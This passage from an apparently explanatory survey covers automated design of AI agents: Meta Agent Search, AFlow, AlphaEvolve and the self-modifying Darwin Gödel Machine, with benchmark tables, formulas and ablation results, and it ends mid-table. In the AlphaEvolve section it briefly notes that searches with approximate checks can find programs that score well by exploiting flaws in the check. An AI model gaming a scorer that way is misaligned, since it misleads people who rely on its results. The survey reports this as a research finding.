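The gains in reading and maths are large. On MMLU and GPQA the intervals overlap, and Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge, which no workflow can supply. The ARC intervals also overlap, and Hu and colleagues picked their top ARC agents by test accuracy, so the test was not fully held out and 13.7% is probably a little too high. The intervals reflect the noise in evaluating an agent, not how much the result would change if someone repeated the search.

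GPT-4o wrote the discovered agents' prompts and code, which also complicates the comparison with hand-designed agents. Some of the gain may come from knowledge that a stronger model wrote into a weaker model's scaffold.

Agents that the search found on MGSM also did well on other maths benchmarks. The best one scored 69.5% on GSM8K, against 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent. On GSM-Hard the scores were 31.2% and 18.0%, and on two easier benchmarks it led by about three points. Outside maths, it beat the best hand-designed agent by almost five points on DROP but trailed by about three points on both MMLU and GPQA, a gap within the noise.

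The agents ranked differently when run on a different model. The ARC agent described above scored 38.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, slightly below Self-Refine at 39.3%. Another agent found by the search, with simpler feedback and more rounds of refinement, scored 48.3%. Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 was poor at judging its own answers and needed elaborate feedback, while stronger models do better with simpler feedback.

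A run cost about $500 on ARC and $300 on the other benchmarks, mostly for evaluation.

### Whether the archive helps the designer

Maths agents from a search that started with an empty archive scored 14 points higher than those from a seeded one, an early hint that reading past designs can limit the designer. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) tested this on the same four question-answering benchmarks. It compared three versions of the search, in which the meta-agent read different sets of designs: all earlier ones, only the seven original seeds, or the seven best so far.

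| What the meta-agent reads | Mean test score | MGSM alone |
|---|---|---|
| No search (best seed) | 49.0 | 38.4 |
| All earlier designs, as in Meta Agent Search | 52.2 | 41.2 |
| Only the seven seeds | 55.9 | 51.8 |
| The seven best designs so far | 55.2 | 53.5 |

The original Meta Agent Search did worse than a version that ignored all earlier designs. Another version, which used only the best earlier designs as parents, scored highest on the training questions. On the test questions, it differed from the version that ignored earlier designs by only 0.7 points, which is too little to be meaningful with three runs of each version. The agents also tended to solve the same questions, especially when the meta-agent read only the best designs, which reduced the benefit of keeping several agents and choosing among them.

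El and colleagues also asked when a search pays for itself. A discovered agent has to offset the cost of the search and usually a higher cost per question. On DROP and MMLU, the version that read only the seeds reached a lower cost per correct answer than the best seed after about 15,000 questions. In the other cases, the gain never justified the cost.

### AFlow: a tree of edits

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) also represents workflows as code but changes how the search picks a parent and what information the designer receives about it. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs that grows a tree of possibilities and spends more effort on promising branches. Each point in AFlow's tree is a complete workflow, and each link between points is one edit. The designer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, can use ready-made building blocks called operators, including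 one that writes and runs Python and one that picks the most consistent of several answers.

The search starts from a nearly blank workflow. In each round it chooses a parent from the three best workflows and the original blank one. With n candidates, it picks candidate i with probability

P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max)),

where sᵢ is its score, s_max is the best score, λ = 0.2 and α = 0.4. The first term gives every candidate a minimum chance, and the second favours high scores. In one search on competition maths, the top three workflows scored 55.1%, 53.8% and 53.1%, and the blank one 48.7%. With scores in percentage points, their chances are about 43%, 27%, 22% and 8%. With scores between 0 and 1, the same formula would give all four almost equal chances.

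The designer reads the chosen workflow, a list of all the edits already tried on it with their scores, and logs of wrong answers, then makes one edit. AFlow runs the edited workflow five times on the validation questions and adds the edit and its result to the original workflow's list. The designer therefore gets a short, relevant history instead of the full archive. The search stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if the top scores stop improving.

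In the maths search, adding the Python operator raised the score from 48.7% to 52.4%. Combining several answers then raised it to 52.8%, and adding a detailed worked solution raised it to 55.1%. But the designer tried the answer-combining edit on the same parent three times, with the same description each time, and the scores were 52.8%, 52.4% and 47.2%. The history did not stop the designer from repeating an edit, and differences in implementation or luck could matter as much as the idea.

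Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to run the workflows in their main comparison.

| Method | HotpotQA | DROP | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH (hardest level) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 68.1 | 68.3 | 87.0 | 71.8 | 92.7 | 48.6 | 72.8 |
| Best hand-designed on average (five answers combined) | 68.9 | 78.8 | 91.6 | 73.6 | 92.7 | 50.4 | 76.0 |
| Meta Agent Search, rerun | 64.5 | 76.6 | 82.4 | 53.4 | 90.8 | 35.4 | 67.2 |
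| AFlow | 73.5 | 80.6 | 94.7 | 83.4 | 93.5 | 56.2 | 80.3 |

HumanEval, like MBPP, consists of short programming tasks. AFlow leads the best hand-designed method by 4.3 points, which Zhang and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 5.7%.

Meta Agent Search performed surprisingly badly. Zhang and colleagues blame the accumulation of past workflows in the designer's prompt, and later results from El and colleagues support that explanation. However, it is unlikely to be the only cause. The original method seeds its archive with chain-of-thought, which averaged 74.7 here, so a search that returned its best validated agent should not normally score 7.5 points lower. The rerun may have differed from the original in other ways.

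AFlow's best-known cost figure is that a cheaper model can match GPT-4o at 4.55% of the price. On HumanEval, DeepSeek-V2.5 with a workflow found by AFlow scored 93.9% for about three cents, while GPT-4o answering directly got the same score for 64 cents. Those prices cover running the test set but not the search. An outside team reported in *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) that one AFlow search, limited to 20 rounds, cost them about $44.

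### The designer never improves

Let Rₜ be the record of designs and scores after t rounds. Both systems then follow the rule

Σₜ₊₁ = μ(Rₜ),

where μ, the designer, stays the same. The search changes only what the designer reads, so the thirty-first design comes from the same designer as the first, however good the agents in between.

If the record doesn't help, the search amounts to drawing designs independently and keeping the best. If their true scores follow a bell curve, the best of 30 designs will on average be about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 300 about 2.9. Trying ten times as many designs therefore gains less than one standard deviation. A designer that learned from its record could do better, but El and colleagues' experiments show little sign of that on held-out questions.

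Hu and colleagues note that the meta-agent is itself an agent, so the same method could in principle improve it, but they left this to future work. An obstacle is that their evaluator scores answers to questions about science or reading passages, and these scores are weak evidence of whether an agent can program other agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine scores agents on programming, and its experiments include a comparison with a fixed-designer version.

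### Workflow search once models plan their own steps

Zhang and colleagues distinguish workflows, which fix the sequence of steps in advance, from autonomous agents, which decide on each step as they go. Models have since taken over more of those decisions. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, describes systems in which a single model breaks up the question, writes search queries, retrieves documents and writes the report. The model is often trained with reinforcement learning on the whole process. Its weights then do much of what workflow code used to do, and a search over scaffolds cannot change them.

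Better models have also left less room for improvement on easy tasks. Hu and colleagues' best transferred agent scored 69.5% on GSM8K with GPT-3.5. GPT-4o-mini scored 92.7% with no workflow, and AFlow raised that score by only 0.8 points.

Some of the structure in searched workflows may also be unnecessary. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), GPT-4o-mini carried out all the roles of an AFlow workflow in a single conversation. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip planning with tools, it succeeded as often as the original separate agents and cost less. It still followed the searched workflow, so this doesn't show whether a recent model would do as well with its own plan. Few studies seem to have tested that directly.

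Later work on workflow search changes when the search happens and what it covers. *HierFlow* (2026) divides a task into subtasks and runs a small tree search on each one at test time, beginning with a direct attempt at an answer. *FlowScout* (2026) includes tool calls as steps in the workflow and uses records of past tasks to guide the search.

*AgentCo-op* (2026) assembles workflows from a library of existing skills, tools and agents instead of searching for them, because search needs representative tasks and a reliable numerical score, which many scientific and practical problems lack. Zhang and colleagues had tried to get around the lack of a score by having GPT-4o grade novels and research ideas. In both trials, GPT-4o and three hired annotators agreed on which round of the search was best but ranked many of the other rounds differently.

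## AlphaEvolve: evolving programs against an automatic scorer

AlphaEvolve is for problems where a program can score every candidate, unlike novel writing, for which AFlow needed GPT-4o as the grader. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe it as Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. It can evolve hundreds of lines of code in any programming language, while FunSearch evolved one short function. It also uses stronger models and needs thousands of samples instead of millions.

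### What the user writes and what the system does

The user starts with a complete program and adds special comments around the only parts that AlphaEvolve may edit. Those parts can be very crude at first, such as functions that return a constant. The user also writes an evaluation function, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better.

The system then repeats this cycle:

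1. A database supplies a parent program and several others as inspiration.
2. A prompt sampler combines these programs with their scores, their outputs and instructions for proposing changes. The user can add background material such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of the lines to find and the lines to put in their place. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster of two models, produces most of the volume, and Gemini 2.0 Pro contributes occasional better ideas.
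4. Evaluators run the child on easy tests first. It moves on to harder tests only if it does well enough.
5. The database stores the child with its scores.

Many cycles run at once, so a slow evaluation doesn't hold up the others. The easy tests save computing time, since a full evaluation can take around 100 hours. For example, if a one-hour test eliminated nine out of ten candidates, evaluating a thousand candidates would take 11,000 hours instead of 100,000.

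The database combines ideas from MAP-Elites with islands like FunSearch's. Users can supply several scores, and Novikov and colleagues found that doing so often improved results even on the one score they cared about. They suggest that programs that do well on different scores tend to have different structures, which gives the model more varied examples to work from.

AlphaEvolve also evolves part of its own prompt. A language model suggests instructions and context for the main prompt, and AlphaEvolve stores these suggestions in a second database and evolves them there. Part of the procedure μ therefore changes during the search, as in Promptbreeder.

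### One cycle on a scheduling problem

Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve on Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine with no free memory can't accept another job even if most of its processors are idle, so poor placement wastes capacity. Borg first finds the machines with enough room for a job, then ranks them with a short function, which is the only part AlphaEvolve evolved.

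The function it found depends on two ratios. Let c be the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

s = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and a higher score is better. The terms c and m favour machines with plenty of room. The sum m/c + c/m equals 2 when c and m are the same and grows as they move apart, so it favours machines where the job would use up processors and memory evenly.

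A small hypothetical case shows how one cycle could add the last two terms. The parent function is −(c + m). Machine X has 4 processors and 12 units of memory free, while machine Y has 6 and 3. Three jobs arrive in order, and the evaluation function counts how many the scheduler places:

- Job 1 needs 2 processors and 1 unit of memory.
- Job 2 needs 4 processors and 10 units.
- Job 3 needs 4 processors and 2 units.

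The parent places only jobs 1 and 3. At the end, 4 processors and 12 units of memory are still free, which would be enough for job 2 if they were on the same machine. The prompt includes the parent's code, its score of 2 and this output. The model replies with an edit that adds m/c and c/m, which changes where job 1 goes:

| Machine | c | m | Parent's score | Child's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
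| X | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.58 | −6.75 |
| Y | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.67 | −2.67 |

The parent sends job 1 to X, and job 2 then fits nowhere. The child sends job 1 to Y, which leaves room for job 2 on X and exactly enough for job 3 on Y. The child scores 3, so it moves on to a harder test and enters the database.

The real search started from the function already in production, and its evaluator was a simulator that used past workloads from Google's data centres. Novikov and colleagues then ran a held-out test on recent workloads, and Google deployed the winning function across all its machines.

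### Results inside Google

Google made all the measurements in this table, on its own systems, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked them.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Compared with | Google's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling in data centres | The function in production | Recovers 0.7% of computing resources on average |
| Tile sizes in a matrix-multiplication kernel for training Gemini | A rule designed by experts | 23% faster on average |
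| The same tile sizes, effect on all of Gemini's training | The same rule | 1% less training time |
| FlashAttention kernel on GPUs | Code already optimised by a compiler | 32% faster |
| Code that runs before and after FlashAttention | The same | 15% faster |

A kernel is a low-level routine for a particular chip, and FlashAttention is a kernel that performs a central step in most language models. The matrix multiplication kernel divides large matrices into tiles, and AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that sets the tile size. Novikov and colleagues collected a set of matrix shapes, used half in the search, and held out the other half for testing. If a 23% speedup in the kernel cut training time by only 1%, the kernel took up roughly a twentieth of that time.

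Sources differ on how much engineering time AlphaEvolve saves. Novikov and colleagues write that the kernel work used to take several months and now takes days, while Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says it used to take weeks. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, but other design tools later detected the same inefficiency independently.

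Training Gemini faster helps produce the next version of the model that writes AlphaEvolve's edits. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains so far as moderate, and each round of this feedback loop takes months.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

The usual method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is also a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

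This works only because Strassen's method never assumes that xy = yx, which is true of numbers but generally not of blocks. Novikov and colleagues note in a footnote that other algorithms use fewer than 49 multiplications but, unlike AlphaEvolve's, can't be applied recursively to larger matrices.

Finding such an algorithm means writing a fixed 16 × 16 × 16 array T as a sum

T = Σᵣ uᵣ ⊗ vᵣ ⊗ wᵣ,

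where each term combines three lists of 16 numbers. The number of terms is the number of multiplications. AlphaEvolve did not guess these lists directly. It evolved a program that starts from random numbers and adjusts them step by step until the sum is close to T. The evaluator then rounded the numbers to whole or half values, so that a solution could be exactly correct. The score depended on the smallest number of terms found and on how many random starts reached it.

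The evolved program found a solution with 48 terms, some of which contain complex numbers. AlphaEvolve was probably not the first to reach 48, although Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement on Strassen in this setting for 56 years. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, note that Igor Kaporin published a similar result in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve. He used nonlinear least squares, a conventional numerical method, so evolution was not the only way to find such a solution.

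Kaporin's solution cannot be rewritten without complex numbers, a result that Dumas and colleagues attribute to Moran, Schwartz and Yuan's *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026), but AlphaEvolve's can. One complex multiplication takes at least three real ones, so an algorithm that needs complex numbers is little help with matrices of real numbers.

Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the complex numbers within weeks of the announcement. They used the fact that, for any invertible matrices U, V and W,

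(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W.

Changing A and B in this way turns one multiplication algorithm into another with the same number of multiplications but different coefficients. A suitable choice of U, V and W made all the coefficients rational.

| Algorithm | Multiplications | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 64 | Any number system |
| Strassen applied twice (1969) | 49 | Any number system |
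| AlphaTensor (2022), an earlier Google DeepMind system | 47 | Arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0 |
| Kaporin (2024) | 48 | Needs complex numbers |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | Needs complex numbers as published |
| Dumas and colleagues (2025) | 48 | Wherever division by 2 is possible |

The practical gain is modest. Applied recursively to 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the 48-term algorithm needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's, but this count leaves out additions, which also take time. Rounding errors are another concern for fast algorithms. The 2026 version by Dumas and colleagues reduces these errors but uses more additions. They describe it as the most accurate known algorithm of its kind.

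Besides the 4×4 case, which gets most of the attention, AlphaEvolve reduced the number of multiplications for 13 other matrix sizes. For example, it cut the count for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×6 matrix from 93 to 90. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it tried 54 sizes and matched the best known result on 38, which leaves two where it fell short.

### Open problems in mathematics

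Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the matched constructions were probably already optimal. The percentages are Google's own count, but the company published the constructions, so anyone can check them.

Some improvements are tiny. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres so that all of them touch a central one, where the previous record was 592. On a problem of Paul Erdős about overlapping sets, it lowered an upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

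In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) extended this work to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several. The study reports failures more openly than most, but it isn't an independent test, because Wagner had helped develop AlphaEvolve's mathematical applications, and Tao and Gómez-Serrano had suggested many of the earlier problems.

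For most problems, Georgiev and colleagues evolved a program that searches for a solution instead of one that states the solution. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best construction so far. A single slow call to a language model can then lead to millions of trials that each take little computation. Programs that make large, rough improvements tend to do best early in a run, and programs that make fine adjustments do best later. Several programs in succession often contribute to the final construction, which makes it hard to explain how the search found it.

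A second approach, which they call generalizer mode, asks for one program that works for every problem size. Georgiev and colleagues used it on finite-field Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction, the aim being to use as few points as possible. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set of at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The previous bound had the same first two terms but was less precise about the rest. In one case, another Google system, Deep Think, wrote a proof for a construction that AlphaEvolve had found, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. In four and five dimensions, the proofs were too hard for AlphaProof and the mathematicians checked them by hand.

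Georgiev and colleagues found that experts in a problem always got much better results with AlphaEvolve than non-experts did. In one experiment on Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets, AlphaEvolve found only weak constructions until the researchers told it what size was possible. It then found better ones immediately and eventually reached that size. The researchers did not give it a method, but they did reveal that a much better answer existed, which a researcher would not know for a truly open problem.

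They also compared a strong language model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. On an easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but was still far cheaper overall. It beat the best published bound for a few dollars. On Nikodym sets, it couldn't find the most elaborate constructions. Runs with only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a weak one, perhaps because the weak model added variety.

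Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that people could have found with existing mathematics, but only with a lot of time and effort. They don't recommend it for problems that require a deep new idea. Its constructions also usually prove a bound in only one direction. For example, an arrangement of 593 spheres proves that 593 is possible but leaves open whether 594 is.

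### What happened when parts were removed

Novikov and colleagues tested how much five parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing them one at a time. They tested all five removals on matrix multiplication, and two of them also on the problem of how many spheres can touch a central sphere.

| Version | What changed | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | The model always started from the same initial program | Both |
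| No context | The prompt had no added information about the problem | Both |
| No evolved meta-prompt | The model no longer suggested instructions for its own prompt | Matrices |
| Small model only | One small model replaced the mixture of models | Matrices |
| No full-file evolution | Only the loss function, which measures a solution's error, could change | Matrices |

Every removal made the results worse, and Novikov and colleagues say each part contributes significantly. They plot performance against computing budget, averaged over three runs per version, which is few for such a random process.

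The most relevant comparison is with the version without evolution, which gives the model many attempts but never lets it build on an earlier success. Its weaker results suggest that inheritance helped on these two problems, though a better-designed form of repeated sampling might perform better than this one. As with SePO, the test of the meta-prompt suggests that changing part of μ can help, but not that the improvements compound.

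### Release and open versions

In May 2025, Google DeepMind planned to give selected academics early access to AlphaEvolve. Google has since made it a product for its cloud customers. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, an undated documentation page, asks customers for working code and at least one measure of performance. It advises against using AlphaEvolve to write a program from a plain-English description or to tidy up code. It also rules out linear programming and similar problems, where existing algorithms give exact answers and would probably do better. The page reports no customer results.

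Other researchers have built open versions, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another, which uses island populations and was tested on some of AlphaEvolve's original problems. Its stated motivation is that AlphaEvolve's closed code and proprietary models make the results hard to reproduce. Without access to the system, the mathematical constructions are easy to check, but the search that found them is hard to repeat.

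### Why the scorer decides where it works

Language models make many mistakes, but with an exact scorer, a search can try thousands of bad ideas with little risk of accepting one. Checking a 48-term matrix algorithm means checking 4,096 equations, one for each entry of T. Checking an arrangement of 593 spheres means confirming that none of the 175,528 pairs overlap. Both checks take very little time, even though the solutions were difficult to find.

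Speed matters for the same reason. A program can try many constructions within its time limit if each test takes a second, but AlphaEvolve can't practically test thousands of candidates if each one needs a week-long laboratory experiment. Novikov and colleagues say the main limitation is that AlphaEvolve needs an automatic evaluator. This requirement excludes much of the natural sciences.

An exact scorer can still give too little guidance. Georgiev and colleagues tried to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. Counting the touching pairs would give a near miss no more credit than a bad attempt. A score based on the distances between cylinders gave better results sooner. The score for matrix multiplication also rewarded gradual progress, because a program could raise its score by reaching the same number of terms from more random starts.

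Some of Google's own applications had less reliable scorers, and the engineers compensated in other ways. The data-centre simulator is approximate, but the ranking function can only choose among machines that Borg has already approved, so a bad function wastes capacity without breaking anything. Changing the tile sizes affects how fast a matrix multiplication runs but not its answer. For FlashAttention, the search compared outputs on random inputs, which can't rule out every error, so human experts confirmed the final code. When the check is approximate and nothing else protects against errors, the search may find programs that score well by exploiting flaws in the check, as Georgiev and colleagues saw in some of their experiments.

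Agents are harder to score than matrix algorithms because their results vary between runs and every run costs money. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to write programs that call language models, for a function-guessing game and a set of logic puzzles. This is close to evolving an agent's scaffold, but an agent that works on real software needs a much broader test.

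## The Darwin Gödel Machine: coding agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) replaces the fixed designer in Meta Agent Search with coding agents that each edit their own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea of a self-rewriting program from Jürgen Schmidhuber, but it tests rewrites on coding tasks instead of requiring a proof that they are beneficial.

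### From proof to testing

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself. It starts with a problem solver, which may be quite poor, and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and the utility the program should maximise. A typical choice is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life,

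u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)],

where r(t) is the reward at time t and T is the end of its life. The axioms also cover the cost of computation, including the time that goes into searching for proofs.

The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher generates a candidate rewriting program, called *switchprog*, along with an attempted proof.
2. It checks whether the proof shows that running *switchprog* now leads to higher utility than leaving the code as it is.
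3. If so, the machine runs *switchprog*, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

To meet the condition in the second step, the proof has to show that changing the code now is better than leaving it as it is and searching further, which could lead to a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and resources, and that the machine cannot get stuck on a local optimum.

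But the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof from a given set of axioms. For coding agents, the more ordinary problem is that the value of a change, such as adding a tool for running tests, depends on how a language model with billions of weights responds to it and on which tasks come up. Zhang and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to prove that such a change will help.

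The DGM tests a change to an agent's code by making it and counting how many tasks the new agent solves. The result is evidence that the change helps, but not a guarantee. Relying on this test also means the search can get stuck on a local optimum, so the DGM keeps an archive.

The system also relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is better at modifying itself. This is plausible, since the agent modifies itself by editing a code repository, but fixing a bug in a web framework is not quite the same job as improving an agent. Sakana AI, which developed the system with Jeff Clune's lab at the University of British Columbia, presents the assumption as a result in its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, but the experiments test it only indirectly. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, single out the same assumption in coding agents that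 edit themselves.

### How an agent produces its successor

The archive starts with one deliberately simple agent. It has a short prompt and two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that views and edits files. The editing tool works only on whole files, so the model has to rewrite the entire file to change one line.

One round goes like this:

1. The search draws a parent from the archive.
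2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It also sees the patch the parent wrote, the benchmark's private tests for that task and the test results. It lists possible improvements, picks one and writes it up like an issue on GitHub.
3. The parent receives this issue as a programming task and edits a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The search tests the child on 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it can, 50 more tasks follow. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140.
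5. A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, whatever its score. The search discards the rest.

The main experiment produced 80 child agents, two at a time. Its 200 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues from Python projects. Human reviewers had confirmed that the issues were solvable. Of the 200 tasks, 153 came from the web framework Django. The agents used an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet both to solve tasks and to edit themselves.

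A second experiment used Polyglot, a benchmark whose exercises cover six programming languages and mostly require writing a single file. The agents used o3-mini during the tests but still used Claude when editing themselves. A child had to score more than 40% on the first 10 tasks to move on to a set of 50.

In the notation used earlier, let A_Σ be the agent with scaffold Σ, and let d be the issue that o1 writes. Then

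Σ′ = A_Σ(Σ, d).

The parent agent uses its scaffold to edit that same scaffold's code. Most of the surrounding procedure stays fixed, including the rule for choosing parents, the archive and the tests. Zhang and colleagues kept the search procedure fixed because evolving it too could take far more computation.

The diagnosis step is also fixed. o1 does the diagnosis, and its instructions include advice from people, such as making tools work in any repository and avoiding loops that might never end. The agent gets better at carrying out ideas during a run, but o1, which supplies the ideas, doesn't improve. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental reason why the agent couldn't do its own diagnosis. They chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available.

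All of this ran in a sandbox with time limits. The public code repository for *Darwin Gödel Machine* includes a link to the models' logs and a warning that running the system means executing untrusted code written by a model.

### Choosing a parent

The DGM favours agents that score well but have few children. Let α be an agent's score between 0 and 1, and n the number of its children that can still edit code. Its weight is

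w = s · h, where s = 1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) and h = 1/(1 + n).

The chance of drawing an agent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor, s, rises steeply with the agent's score and is more than ten times as large at 50% as at 20%. The second factor halves the weight once the agent has one working child and cuts it to a third of its original value once it has two.

Suppose the archive holds three agents:

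| Agent | Score α | Working children n | s | h | Weight w | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 45% |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 53% |
| C | 0.2 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 2% |

B is more likely than A to be the next parent, although A solves many more tasks. If A had only three working children, its weight would be 0.125, slightly higher than B's. C has little chance of being chosen, but the rule excludes only agents with a perfect score.

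Children that can no longer edit code don't count towards n. An agent that keeps producing broken children therefore keeps its full weight, and the search may try to modify it many times. This could be useful if the failures are due to bad luck, but less so if something in the agent's code makes it hard to modify.

The DGM uses its archive only to supply parents, and o1 receives one parent and one failed task at a time. The prompt therefore doesn't grow with the archive, unlike in Meta Agent Search, where the designer reads the whole archive.

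### What the agents changed

The best agent scored 50.0% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0% for the base agent. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain about two thirds as large.

OpenHands, a human-designed open-source agent, scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same Claude model, so the DGM caught up with a good human design but didn't clearly improve on it. Much of the DGM's 30-point gain was possible because the base agent used its model poorly. The leading closed-source agents still did better on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, the DGM's best agent scored well above Aider, a popular coding agent whose developers had tested it on that benchmark for over a year.

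Six edits led to the best SWE-bench agent:

| Edit | Effect |
|---|---|
| Patch check | Rejects a patch that is empty or changes only test files, then tries again, up to three attempts in all |
| Partial viewing | Shows selected lines of a file instead of the whole file |
| Text replacement | Replaces an exact piece of text, provided it occurs only once, instead of overwriting the file |
| Summaries | Condenses all but the last two messages when the conversation gets too long for the model |
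| Several candidates | Writes up to three patches, runs existing tests on each and has a model choose one |
| Record of attempts | Shows the model its earlier patches and their test results, and asks it to choose only when the best patches tie |

These are sensible engineering improvements, but they don't amount to a radically new kind of agent. The top ARC agent from Meta Agent Search also wrote several solutions, tested them and picked the best.

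The Polyglot run produced a similar set of features. Its best agent can view part of a file, replace or insert text, and undo an edit. It makes up to three attempts at a task, using a report of the test results from earlier attempts, and has separate code for reading the test output of several programming languages. The overlap may mean that these features are generally useful, but it may also reflect the kind of improvement o1 tends to suggest, since both runs used o1 for diagnosis.

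How a change is implemented can matter as much as the idea behind it. Agents 6 and 24 in the SWE-bench run both came from attempts to make file editing more precise. Agent 6 kept the old edit command, added options for editing by line or token, and scored 23.3%. Agent 24 replaced the command with the simple text replacement in the table and scored 40.5%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the code changes show that agent 24's parent could already view parts of a file, while agent 6's could not.

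The path to the best agent also included two children, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both. Zhang and colleagues treat them as stepping stones, though the evidence comes from a single run, as it did for Meta Agent Search.

### What self-editing and the archive contributed

Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM with three reduced versions:

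| Version | Parent | Agent that makes the edit | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | Weighted draw from the archive | The parent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | Best agent so far | The parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed modifier | Weighted draw from the archive | Always the base agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | Latest working agent | The parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Base agent | No search | None | 20.0% | 14.0% |

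The fixed-modifier version is the closest to Meta Agent Search. It replaces A_Σ with A_Σ₀, where Σ₀ is the base agent's scaffold. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full DGM, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24, so more than half of the gain did not require improving the agent that makes the edits. Its progress slowed early, which fits the idea that an agent limited to overwriting whole files struggles to modify more complicated code.

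The share of working children is more direct evidence about self-modification. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the DGM's children (41 of 80) could still edit code, compared with 32.5% (26 of 80) under the fixed modifier. Evolved agents apparently broke their own code less often than the base agent did when it modified them. This fits the key assumption only partly, because a child that can still edit code may be no better than its parent.

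The version without an archive barely improved on SWE-bench and did not improve at all on Polyglot. However, this version also removes selection, since it always builds on the latest agent that can still edit code, even if that agent scores much worse than its parent. Its poor results may come mostly from keeping changes that lower performance, rather than from lacking an archive.

The greedy version, which always builds on the best agent so far, is a better test of whether weaker agents make useful parents. It scored 10.3 points lower than the full DGM on SWE-bench and 8 points lower on Polyglot. If these differences are reliable, building on weaker agents too helped about as much as self-modification did.

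Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full DGM on Polyglot. Three runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the lead over the greedy and fixed-modifier versions is larger than the usual difference between DGM runs. Results from the reduced versions may vary more, however. The lack of repeats on SWE-bench also matters because noise can affect which agent scores highest.

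### Transfer to other models and tasks

An evolved agent is ordinary code, so it can run on a different model without another search. Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent from each benchmark with different models, and also tested it on the other benchmark.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model in the test | Base agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (as in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
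| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
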